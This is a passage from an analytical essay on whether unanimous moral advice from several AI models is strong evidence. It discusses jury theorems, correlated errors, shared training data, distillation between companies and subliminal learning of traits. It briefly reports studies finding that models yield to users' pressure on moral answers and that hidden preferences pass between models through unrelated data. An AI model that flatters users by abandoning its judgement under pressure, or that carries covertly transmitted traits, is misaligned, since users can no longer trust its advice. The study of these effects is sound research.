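Models may still be competent on many moral questions. Most people can work out for themselves whether to return a lost wallet, and where almost everyone agrees after centuries of argument, popular opinion is a decent guide to the answer. Machidon and colleagues found that several models matched the majority view of their human annotators more than 90% of the time on everyday wrongdoing, but that two of the open models matched it only 73% of the time on questions of justice.

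Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers have been too pessimistic about models' moral reasoning. They reanalyzed MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. Leading models' answers had covered only around 60–75% of these points. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves, three leading models' lists included 84–89% of the philosophers' points, as judged by another language model. Models also added many points that the philosophers had left out.

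This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 81% on the same task, so identifying them may not be very hard. All five of Mara's advisors could surely list the claims of family and strangers, but even a complete list would not settle her question of how much weight to give each.

The dilemmas in such tests are also much tidier than those in life. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had 590 people compare moral analyses by six models, all now outdated, with the best analyses they had collected from laypeople. On published dilemmas, the models did at least as well as the laypeople on all five aspects of moral reasoning that the researchers asked about. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly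 worse than people at picking out what mattered. Newer models may well do better, but Mara's advisors still know only what she chose to tell them, and she may have left out whatever matters most, such as a promise she made to her brother.

A model's good performance on familiar questions is a reason to trust it on a new one only if it performs well for the right reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing models' ethics, makes this distinction in UAB Reporter (2026). A model can give appropriate answers without basing them on morally relevant considerations, and May does not think current systems have been shown to do more than that. Condorcet's theorem requires only that advisors be right often enough, for whatever reason. But Mara has no record of how often her advisors are right about changes like hers, so she has to infer it from their record on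 other questions.

That inference is risky because competence depends on the kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who are right more often than not overall can still be wrong more often than not about a particular kind of question, such as confusing cases. Proposals to revise someone's values are probably among the harder kinds. Someone with an ordinary moral question takes most of their values for granted and wants to know what follows from them, whereas Mara is asking whether the values themselves should change. Thoughtful people have long disagreed about family and strangers, so a model could not have learned a settled answer. If an advisor is wrong, nobody may ever find out, since Mara would judge the result by her new values.

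How often models agree reflects the gap between easy and hard questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 moral scenarios. If they were independent and each had a competence of 0.6, all five would agree, rightly or wrongly, only about 9% of the time. To agree as often as these did, independent models would need a competence of about 0.95. That is believable for simple moral questions, though the models may also have agreed because they were not independent. On the other 21 scenarios, their agreement was no better than chance. Low agreement was to be expected there, because the researchers selected those scenarios for disagreement. Still, a high average score could easily hide a group of questions on which competence is close to one half.

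Models also seem to hold their moral views less firmly than their factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports how nine models responded when users pressed them to change their answers. They scored 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, where 1 means that models yield as readily to a push towards the wrong answer as to a push towards the right one. The result was much the same on questions where at least seven of the nine had agreed before being pressed, so initial agreement did not mean that the models could tell a good correction from a bad one.

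Even a single model's competence on a question like Mara's may depend on how it is asked. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it advised real people in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The two answers can't both be right for the same person. Mara might get five recommendations to care more about strangers if she asks bluntly, but much milder advice if she talks about her family first.

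## What common causes do to the value of agreement

Five matching recommendations raised Mara's probability from 0.30 to 0.76, assuming her advisors were independent. Independence can be causal or probabilistic. Advisors are causally independent if no advisor's answer influences another's. They are probabilistically independent if learning whether one advisor is right does not change the probability that another is. Mara's assistants are probably causally independent while she consults them, because each answers in a separate conversation without seeing the others' answers. But multiplying their five likelihood ratios together, as she did, requires probabilistic independence.

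### Advisors who never communicate

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* gives the example of a government that, late in 2007, asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and makes sure they cannot talk to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that the economists may still all be wrong together. Published figures may make the banks look healthier than they are, or the economists may all interpret them with the same faulty theory. Even the weather could link their answers, by giving them all headaches.

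Each of these is a common cause, a factor that influences the answers of two or more advisors. Common causes usually make advisors right or wrong together. If one economist is wrong, for example, the published figures may be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are probabilistically independent as soon as voters stop influencing each other.

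The truth is a common cause that does no harm. Competent jurors tend to agree because each of them responds to whether the defendant is guilty. Condorcet's theorem allows for this, since its usual form requires jurors to be independent only once the truth is held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, show that even if no juror influences another, this requirement is guaranteed to hold only when the truth is the sole common cause. If sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, one juror's mistaken "innocent" vote is evidence of sunny weather, and so a reason to expect the same mistake from the next juror.

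Mara creates a common cause when she writes her description. Giving all five assistants the same description makes their answers easier to compare, but it also means they all lack the same information. If she leaves out a promise to her brother, all five will advise her as if she had never made it. So would a sixth assistant, however different its training.

### When everyone has the same evidence

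Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine how a shared source of information affects a jury. If each juror found a separate clue at the crime scene, every new juror would add evidence. In most trials, though, all the jurors hear the same evidence and must by law ignore everything else, so a new juror adds only another interpretation of that evidence.

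Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Sensible jurors may all vote to convict, and adding more of them will not help. Or suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way. If Condorcet's assumption held, the first ten votes would not help you predict the eleventh.

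In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence, and the votes are independent given that evidence. Each juror has a better than even chance of voting as an ideal interpreter would, meaning someone who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the truth. By Condorcet's reasoning, the majority of a very large jury will almost certainly agree with the ideal interpreter. But the ideal interpreter is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. So as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, a limit that more skilled jurors cannot raise.

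This limit applies even to unanimous juries. As a unanimous jury grows, the probability that the defendant is guilty approaches the probability of guilt given that the evidence points to guilt. Dietrich and List note that if the latter probability is too low for a conviction, even ten million unanimous jurors are not enough.

Mara's case can illustrate the model with some invented numbers. Suppose that what people have written about family and strangers points to the right answer with probability 0.8, whichever answer that is, and that each assistant interprets it correctly two times in three. Each assistant is then right 60% of the time, as before. Five unanimous assistants would raise Mara's probability from 0.30 to 0.61, and a million would raise it only to 0.63, because they all interpret the same material.

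Whether the limit applies in ethics depends on what moral truth is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when mathematicians vote on a conjecture, logic fixes the answer, so they could in principle reach it whatever they have read. If moral truths can be reached by reasoning alone, a good enough assistant could notice that most of what people have written is mistaken. It would have to reason from that same writing, however, and Queloz doubts whether truths about values fit together, which suggests that this would be harder than in mathematics. If the right answer is instead a fact about what Mara would value on reflection, the evidence is mostly her own description, and the limit applies fully.

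### Independent or competent, but not both

According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if things that do not influence each other are correlated, their common causes explain the correlation, and it disappears once we hold those causes fixed. So the economists' errors become independent again if we consider only cases with exactly the same evidence, background theories and weather. The theorem then requires the economists to be competent in those particular circumstances, but some circumstances mislead nearly everyone.

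Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that judges are competent and independent, and both assumptions must hold for the same kind of case. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) shows how easy it is to overlook this requirement. A judge who decides most cases correctly seems competent. Judges also seem independent once we fix everything they share in a particular case, because nothing is left to link their votes. Both claims may be true, but the first is about a case picked at random and the second is about a single case with its circumstances fixed.

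Mara has the same difficulty. For a moral question picked at random, her assistants are plausibly right more often than not, but they are not independent. For her own question, with everything the assistants share held fixed, they may well be independent, but she doesn't know whether they are competent. To find out, she would have to know whether the shared circumstances are misleading. Dietrich argues that this can be even harder than answering the original question, because circumstances are misleading when they point away from the right answer. If all the assistants lean strongly one way, Mara can infer that their competence on her question is close to either 1 or 0, but she can't tell which from their answers.

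Competence on average is therefore not enough to make a large group reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper gives an example in which half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each person is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. One person is right 74% of the time on average, and a small group does about as well. A very large group does worse than one person. It is right only half the time, because its majority is almost certain to be right about the easy problems and wrong about the difficult ones.

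The competence-sensitive jury theorem replaces Condorcet's assumptions with more plausible ones. It requires independence only once we hold the common causes fixed. It also allows competence to vary with the circumstances, as long as high values are at least as common as the matching low ones. Competence of 0.6 must be at least as probable as 0.4, for instance, and 0.9 at least as probable as 0.1. (The example above breaks this rule, since 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never.) On these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, or at least no less reliable, but their reliability levels off at

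P(the circumstances favor the truth) + ½ × P(the circumstances are neutral)

Circumstances favor the truth when they give each advisor a better than even chance of being right. They are neutral when that chance is exactly even, and then even a huge panel is no more reliable than a coin toss. If circumstances favor economists 80% of the time and mislead them the other 20%, a huge panel of them will be right 80% of the time.

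The theorem does not establish how often circumstances favor the truth. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest a reason to expect that they do more often than not. People who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse all their opinions and would then usually be right. This is a good argument about weather forecasters, who find out whether they were right, but it is much weaker for advice about values, which nobody can reliably score. And if most questions mislead people, a simple version of the theorem in the same paper implies that every increase in the size of the panel makes the majority less reliable.

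A panel could avoid the limit if each new member brought new evidence, as when doctors each run their own test on a patient. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that something about the patient's body might spoil every test. Mara would have a similar problem even if each assistant interviewed her separately, because all five would be hearing from someone who does not want to think about the famine.

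### If the five answers may be copies

How much common causes weaken Mara's evidence depends on how they work, but a simple case shows that the effect can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single cause determined all five answers, making them in effect copies of one answer, and a 50% chance that the advisors are independent. In either case, each advisor has a competence of 0.6.

If the change is an improvement, all five recommend it with probability 0.6 when they are copies and 0.6⁵ when they are independent. If it is not, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.4⁵. The likelihood ratio is therefore

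(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵) = 0.339 / 0.205 = 1.65

Five independent advisors gave a ratio of 7.59. Mara's probability now rises only from 0.30 to 0.41. A single advisor would have raised it to 0.39, so the other four added almost nothing, even though she thought there was an even chance that the advisors were fully independent.

The agreement that was supposed to convince Mara is also strong evidence that the five advisors are copies, and so that she has heard only one opinion. Copies always agree, but five independent advisors would do so only about 9% of the time. If Mara learned only that the five had agreed, her probability that they were copies should rise from 0.50 to 0.92. It rises to 0.94 when she learns that they all recommended a change she had thought unlikely to be good.

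If one of the five had dissented, Mara would know that they were not copies, and a four-to-one vote among independent advisors would put her confidence at 0.59. So she should be more confident after a four-to-one vote than after a unanimous one. Adding more advisors who agree can also lower her confidence, as the table shows.

| Unanimous advisors | Mara's probability if they are certainly independent | If there is a 10% chance that they are copies | If there is a 50% chance that they are copies |
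|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

When all ten advisors agree, even a 10% chance of copying lowers Mara's confidence from near certainty to below 50%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in other kinds of evidence. In one example, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay but not in Italian clay, with an error rate of 30%. About 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability of a British origin peaks at five positive tests. It then falls back towards 50%, because each additional positive makes it more likely that the pot is one of the contaminated 1%.

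Gunn and colleagues then apply the model to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Experiments suggest that witnesses miss a guilty suspect 48% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that they pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable, starting from even odds. If only one in ten thousand is that bad, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him to death. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that judges must wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defense.

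A biased line-up weakens the evidence from agreement more than copying does. If Mara's assistants all copy one answer, that answer is still right 60% of the time, so her probability never falls below the 0.39 that one advisor would give her. Witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Similarly, if there were a 50% chance that something made all five assistants recommend generosity to everyone, whether or not it would be an improvement, their unanimity would raise Mara's probability only from 0.30 to 0.31. She doesn't know how likely either failure is, and she can't tell the two apart from the answers.

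### The effective number of advisors

Researchers often summarize dependence in a single figure, the effective number of advisors. This is the number of independent advisors whose combined vote would vary as much as that of the correlated panel. Suppose we score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over many questions, the share of right answers from n independent advisors has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the average correlation between pairs of advisors is r, each advisor's errors are partly repeated by the others, and the variance grows to p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An independent panel would have the same variance if its size were

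n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent advisors on a panel of n is n when there is no correlation between them and 1 when the correlation is perfect. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the average correlation, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.5 can never count for more than two independent advisors.

In Mara's case r is 0.5, because half the time the five answers are identical and half the time they are unrelated. Her effective number of advisors is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. With 1.67 advisors, the formula for independent advisors gives her a probability of 0.46. The correct figure is 0.41, which is equivalent to having about 1.24 independent advisors.

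The formula overstates what unanimity is worth here because it relies on variance, which is an average over everything the panel might have done. That average fully counts the occasions when the five advisors are independent, and on most of those they would have disagreed. Mara has seen them agree, so this is probably not one of those occasions. If they had split four to one, the formula would have understated the vote's worth, because that vote is worth as much as three independent advisors who agree.

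Two panels with the same correlation can also differ in what their unanimity is worth. In a standard model of dependence, each voter decides separately whether to follow an opinion leader, and does so with probability π. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is π². A correlation of 0.5 therefore means each voter follows the leader about 71% of the time. If Mara's five advisors were dependent in this way, their effective number would still be 1.67, but their unanimity would take her to 0.48. The five would seldom all follow the leader at once, so the agreement of those who judged for themselves would add evidence.

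Large panels can be even more deceptive. In the earlier example, where shared writings point the right way 80% of the time, the correlation between any two assistants is only 0.07. The formula implies that an unlimited number of them would be worth 13.5 independent advisors, enough to take Mara to 0.99, but they could actually take her no further than 0.63. Adding advisors cannot remove even a weak correlation if it comes from evidence that sometimes misleads everyone. An opinion leader with a little influence is less of a problem. With a competence of 0.6 and two options, Karge's condition implies that a large enough panel will outvote a mistaken leader if each member follows the leader less than one time in six.

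The effective number is still useful for comparing panels and for predicting how much a majority's accuracy will vary. To judge how much evidence one unanimous recommendation provides, Mara also needs to know why her advisors are correlated.

### Followers who could have disagreed

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem among human experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses a layperson who must choose which of two disagreeing experts to trust and considers counting how many other experts take each side. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Having a thousand such followers should not make the guru's opinion more credible. Similarly, hearing a rumor from a fourth person adds nothing if all four simply accepted what they were told.

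When an expert merely repeats someone else's opinion, their agreement adds no evidence for it, even if the expert, unlike people who spread rumors, has a record of being reliable. An uncritical follower agrees whether the original opinion is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1, no matter how much the follower knows.

David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have replied that few real followers are like this. A student who accepts a teacher's view could have rejected it, and if the student would have spotted a bad mistake, the lack of an objection is some evidence that the teacher didn't make one. On their account, beliefs can depend on one another and still add to the evidence.

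The disagreement is partly about how common Goldman's uncritical followers are. But even when a follower can dissent, their agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one. If they reject 20% of both, their agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose that one of Mara's assistants forms a view, and the other four start from it but check it separately against what she has told them. Each would reject a good recommendation 10% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If all four accept it, her probability rises to 0.64, well above the 0.39 she would reach if they only repeated it and not very far below the 0.76 from five independent advisors.

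So Mara should ask whether an assistant would have objected if the advice had been bad. She doesn't need to dismiss the assistant just because it learned from the same books as the others, or even from another assistant's answers.

### How much disagreement to expect

If unanimity can be a warning sign, it helps to know how often good advisors would disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work this out for panels that meet Condorcet's assumptions, with n advisors of competence p. Jury theorems usually track how often the majority is right. A user cannot see that, but can see how the votes divide. Sasahara and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of "visible dissent", which they define as at least two votes on each side. A single dissenter does not count, since one advisor's slip is enough to explain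 it. With q for 1 − p, the probability is

1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p)

The subtracted terms cover the votes in which at most one advisor differs from the rest. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, so a large panel will almost always be divided, even if its advisors are excellent. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61% of cases. Five independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time would split three to two about 58% of the time. If Mara's assistants are that competent, she should have expected them to be divided.

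As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different speeds. Each new advisor multiplies the probability of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq), and the probability of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when p is four times q, at a competence of 0.8. At or above 0.8, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 0.8, the split eventually becomes more likely, first at 6 advisors when p is 0.6, at 14 when p is 0.7 and at 32 when p is 0.75. Requiring three or four dissenters instead of two changes these panel sizes but leaves the boundary at 0.8. If a split instead requires a fixed share of the panel on each side, the boundary is lower.

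The crossing point probably matters less to a user than the other results, because a correct majority and a visible split can occur together. With 14 advisors, each with a competence of 0.7, they do so 89% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues say that the crossing point is no reason to stop adding advisors. It also depends on how competence varies across questions, not only on the average. If competence is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is 0.7, but a panel of 14 gives a correct majority more often than a visible split. When competence is 0.7 on every question, the same panel gives a visible split more often.

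Their formula is more useful as a baseline. If advisors divide less often than independent advisors of the same competence would, they show what Sasahara and colleagues call a dissent deficit, which may be a sign of common causes. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisors with a competence of 0.7, in which a hidden shared factor influenced every advisor. Independent panels of the same size and competence divided visibly 95% of the time. Panels with a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying scores did so about 82.5% of the time, as often as an independent panel of about 9.4 members would. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate was about 63%, equivalent to an independent panel of about 6.6 members. These equivalent panel sizes are also effective numbers, but they are based on how often the panel splits, so they need not match the results of the variance formula.

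Fourteen independent advisors would all agree on a wrong answer about once in 20 million questions. In the simulations, this happened about once in 2,000 questions with the weaker correlation and about once in 66 with the stronger.

A dissent deficit does not prove dependence. Advisors also agree often when a question is easy, and unequal competence can raise or lower the number of splits. Dependence does not always produce a deficit, either. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of four, each right 70% of the time, that is unanimously right 50% of the time, evenly split 40% of the time and unanimously wrong 10% of the time. Its members' answers are positively correlated, yet independent advisors with the same accuracy would split evenly only 26% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues leave tests on real panels for later work.

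It also leaves open how people react to a divided panel. Users may find conflicting advice tiring to reconcile, or may lose trust in a majority that is probably right. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because if 14 advisors are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues propose experiments that compare showing people every verdict, adding the margin and an estimate of confidence, or giving one reconciled answer with the full vote available. They would limit these methods to questions with a right answer, and think that merging the answers to a question about fairness could hide legitimate disagreement. Whether Mara's question qualifies depends on the first premise of the argument from agreement.

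Repeated sampling from a single model nearly meets the independence assumption. If Mara asked one assistant her question a hundred times in separate conversations, with the same wording and settings, and sorted the answers into yes and no, the answers would be independent draws from whatever that assistant tends to say. But if the assistant were right only 40% of the time on her question, the majority would almost certainly be wrong, and the votes would split just as they would if it were right 60% of the time. The draws are independent only because everything that shaped the assistant is held fixed, including anything that misleads it. Consulting assistants from five companies improves on this only if whatever misleads one of them does not mislead the rest.

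## How separately trained models come to share causes

Five companies built Mara's assistants separately, so she might hope that they make different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped the same about separately written programs. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several people or teams write a program for the same task without communicating, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong at once. Some engineers even proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating every output on which they agreed as correct, which is very nearly the argument Mara is tempted to make.

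### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

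Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, which counts against a shared teacher or curriculum as the cause.

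One task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about the 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also considered the possibility that testing catches unusual mistakes and leaves common ones behind. This could happen with AI advisors too, because developers correct the unusual advice that users complain about, and users are unlikely to complain about a mistake they share.

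Uneven difficulty is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in ten thousand. Their failures are independent among the hard inputs, just as the economists' errors were independent once the evidence was fixed. How much weight to give family and strangers may well be one of the hard inputs in ethics.

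*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students. Twenty-three models, run in five coding tools including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests and were accepted. Two or more of the accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's tool failed, so the mistake was not inevitable.

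Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Those 419 failures presumably came from the common mistake, which a vote cannot correct if most of the programs in the group made it.

Ron and colleagues mention the shared specification, overlapping training text and related models as possible common causes, but their experiment does not separate them. The cause would matter to Mara. An assistant trained in a completely different way would help if the others' mistake comes from their training, but it might make the same mistake if her question is simply hard.

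### Much the same reading

Pretraining gives AI advisors much in common. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that any developer can download, supplied more than half of the training text for both OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Companies now reveal less about their data, but they can all draw on the same web, Wikipedia and published books.

On a question like Mara's, this shared text may favor strangers over family. Charities publish appeals for strangers and philosophers publish arguments for impartiality, but people who routinely support their cousins seldom write essays defending it. All five assistants could have inherited this imbalance. This is only a guess about the web, though, and with so many novels, sermons and advice columns praising family loyalty, the text could favor family instead.

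Models trained on overlapping text can still disagree. After pretraining alone, a model can continue an appeal for famine relief about as easily as a sermon on duties to kin. Its developer then uses post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers in a consistent voice.

### The stage that sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed this process in small open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in preference optimization, it learns to favor the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly paused the training and asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or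 opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular collections: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and Alpaca, which contains artificial exercises in following instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, almost all of it in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca left that probability nearly unchanged and made the same model more supportive by 0.15. The compilers wanted models to follow instructions well and weren't particularly trying to give them opinions about immigration.

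Preference optimization usually changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in the standard collections tend to take the same position and differ mainly in style, so training on them does little to change a model's positions. They call the shifts minimal, which seems a little strong, since one algorithm increased a model's support on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite positions, some algorithms changed the models' values considerably and others hardly changed them.

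The models studied were small, and the study did not examine what pretraining contributes. The largest commercial models go through much more reinforcement learning than these did. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini too.

For Mara, the finding is partly reassuring. The same pretrained model took on different values depending on its examples, so two assistants trained on the same web pages can still end up with different views about strangers. But it also means that a fairly small set of example answers can greatly affect an assistant's values, so it matters who wrote them.

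### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train their own models on answers written by a stronger model, a practice known as distillation, because having people write thousands of good answers is slow and expensive.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say that Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

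The agencies mostly describe skills in programming, mathematics and reasoning, which have little to do with Mara's question. But they also list "Coach/assistant capabilities" among the things DeepSeek copied, and answers that show a model how to coach someone also show it which goals to coach them towards. Some details of the advisory call for caution. For instance, it names GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 first appeared.

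*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. If they do, the copying goes in more directions than the US agencies allege, which would not make the world's assistants any more independent.

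Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In a 2025 project, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. So if Mara writes to a Qwen model in English, she may be using the language in which it learned most from American models.

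An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both claims are about capability, so Mara could accept the second and still worry about values. Distilled examples might add little to a model's capability but change its opinions a lot, as GPT-3.5's conversations did when they made models from both Meta and Alibaba more neutral.

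Suppose three of Mara's assistants are American and two are Chinese. If the Chinese assistants learned their answers to questions about family from American models, all five answers come from one culture. Mara may still find the agreement impressive, because companies in such different societies would seem unlikely to share a prejudice about family. But if the two Chinese assistants only repeat the American ones' answers, the five answers are no stronger evidence than three. With the earlier competence of 0.6, they would raise her confidence to 0.59 at most, not 0.76.

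The Chinese models' answers would be stronger evidence if their developers had removed bad advice from the training data, because the advice that remained would have passed a check that could have rejected it. Developers can do this well in mathematics and programming, where they can check whether a solution works, but they have no such test for advice about one's cousins.

Models can learn from one another without anyone planning it, too. People post chatbots' answers online, and later models read them during pretraining.

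### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can inherit another model's values even when developers train it only on that model's answers about neutral subjects. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they later ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers that cats are its favorite.

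*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and the student shared a base model, meaning the same pretrained model. Their mathematical explanation is that imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, pushes a student with the same starting point towards the teacher in other respects too. If a fondness for strangers could pass this way between any two models, almost any distillation would be a common cause of moral advice.

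Later experiments mostly support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between a Qwen model and OLMo, an openly documented American model, in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed on some of this skill through answers to unrelated questions, but only to a student with the same base model. A student from a different family scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

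*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that the condition is not absolute. They tested hundreds of combinations of very small models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same model, and in those runs the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different designs, it happened in 14% of runs, and the preference typically rose by 2.5 points. They also mention two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose that researchers had filtered, which is closer to the material companies use.

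The effect can be fragile even within a family. Nief and colleagues found that it often vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions, and that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model rather than a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find it after retraining a whole model, so it remains unclear whether full retraining removes the effect. It is also unclear whether students acquire the preference itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may only have picked up the concept of owls. Similarly, an assistant might mention strangers more often without caring more about them.

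Subliminal learning is therefore probably a minor reason for agreement between, say, Claude and DeepSeek, which have different base models. It could matter more if different companies had built several of Mara's assistants on the same open model, which she might not know.

### What the companies ask for

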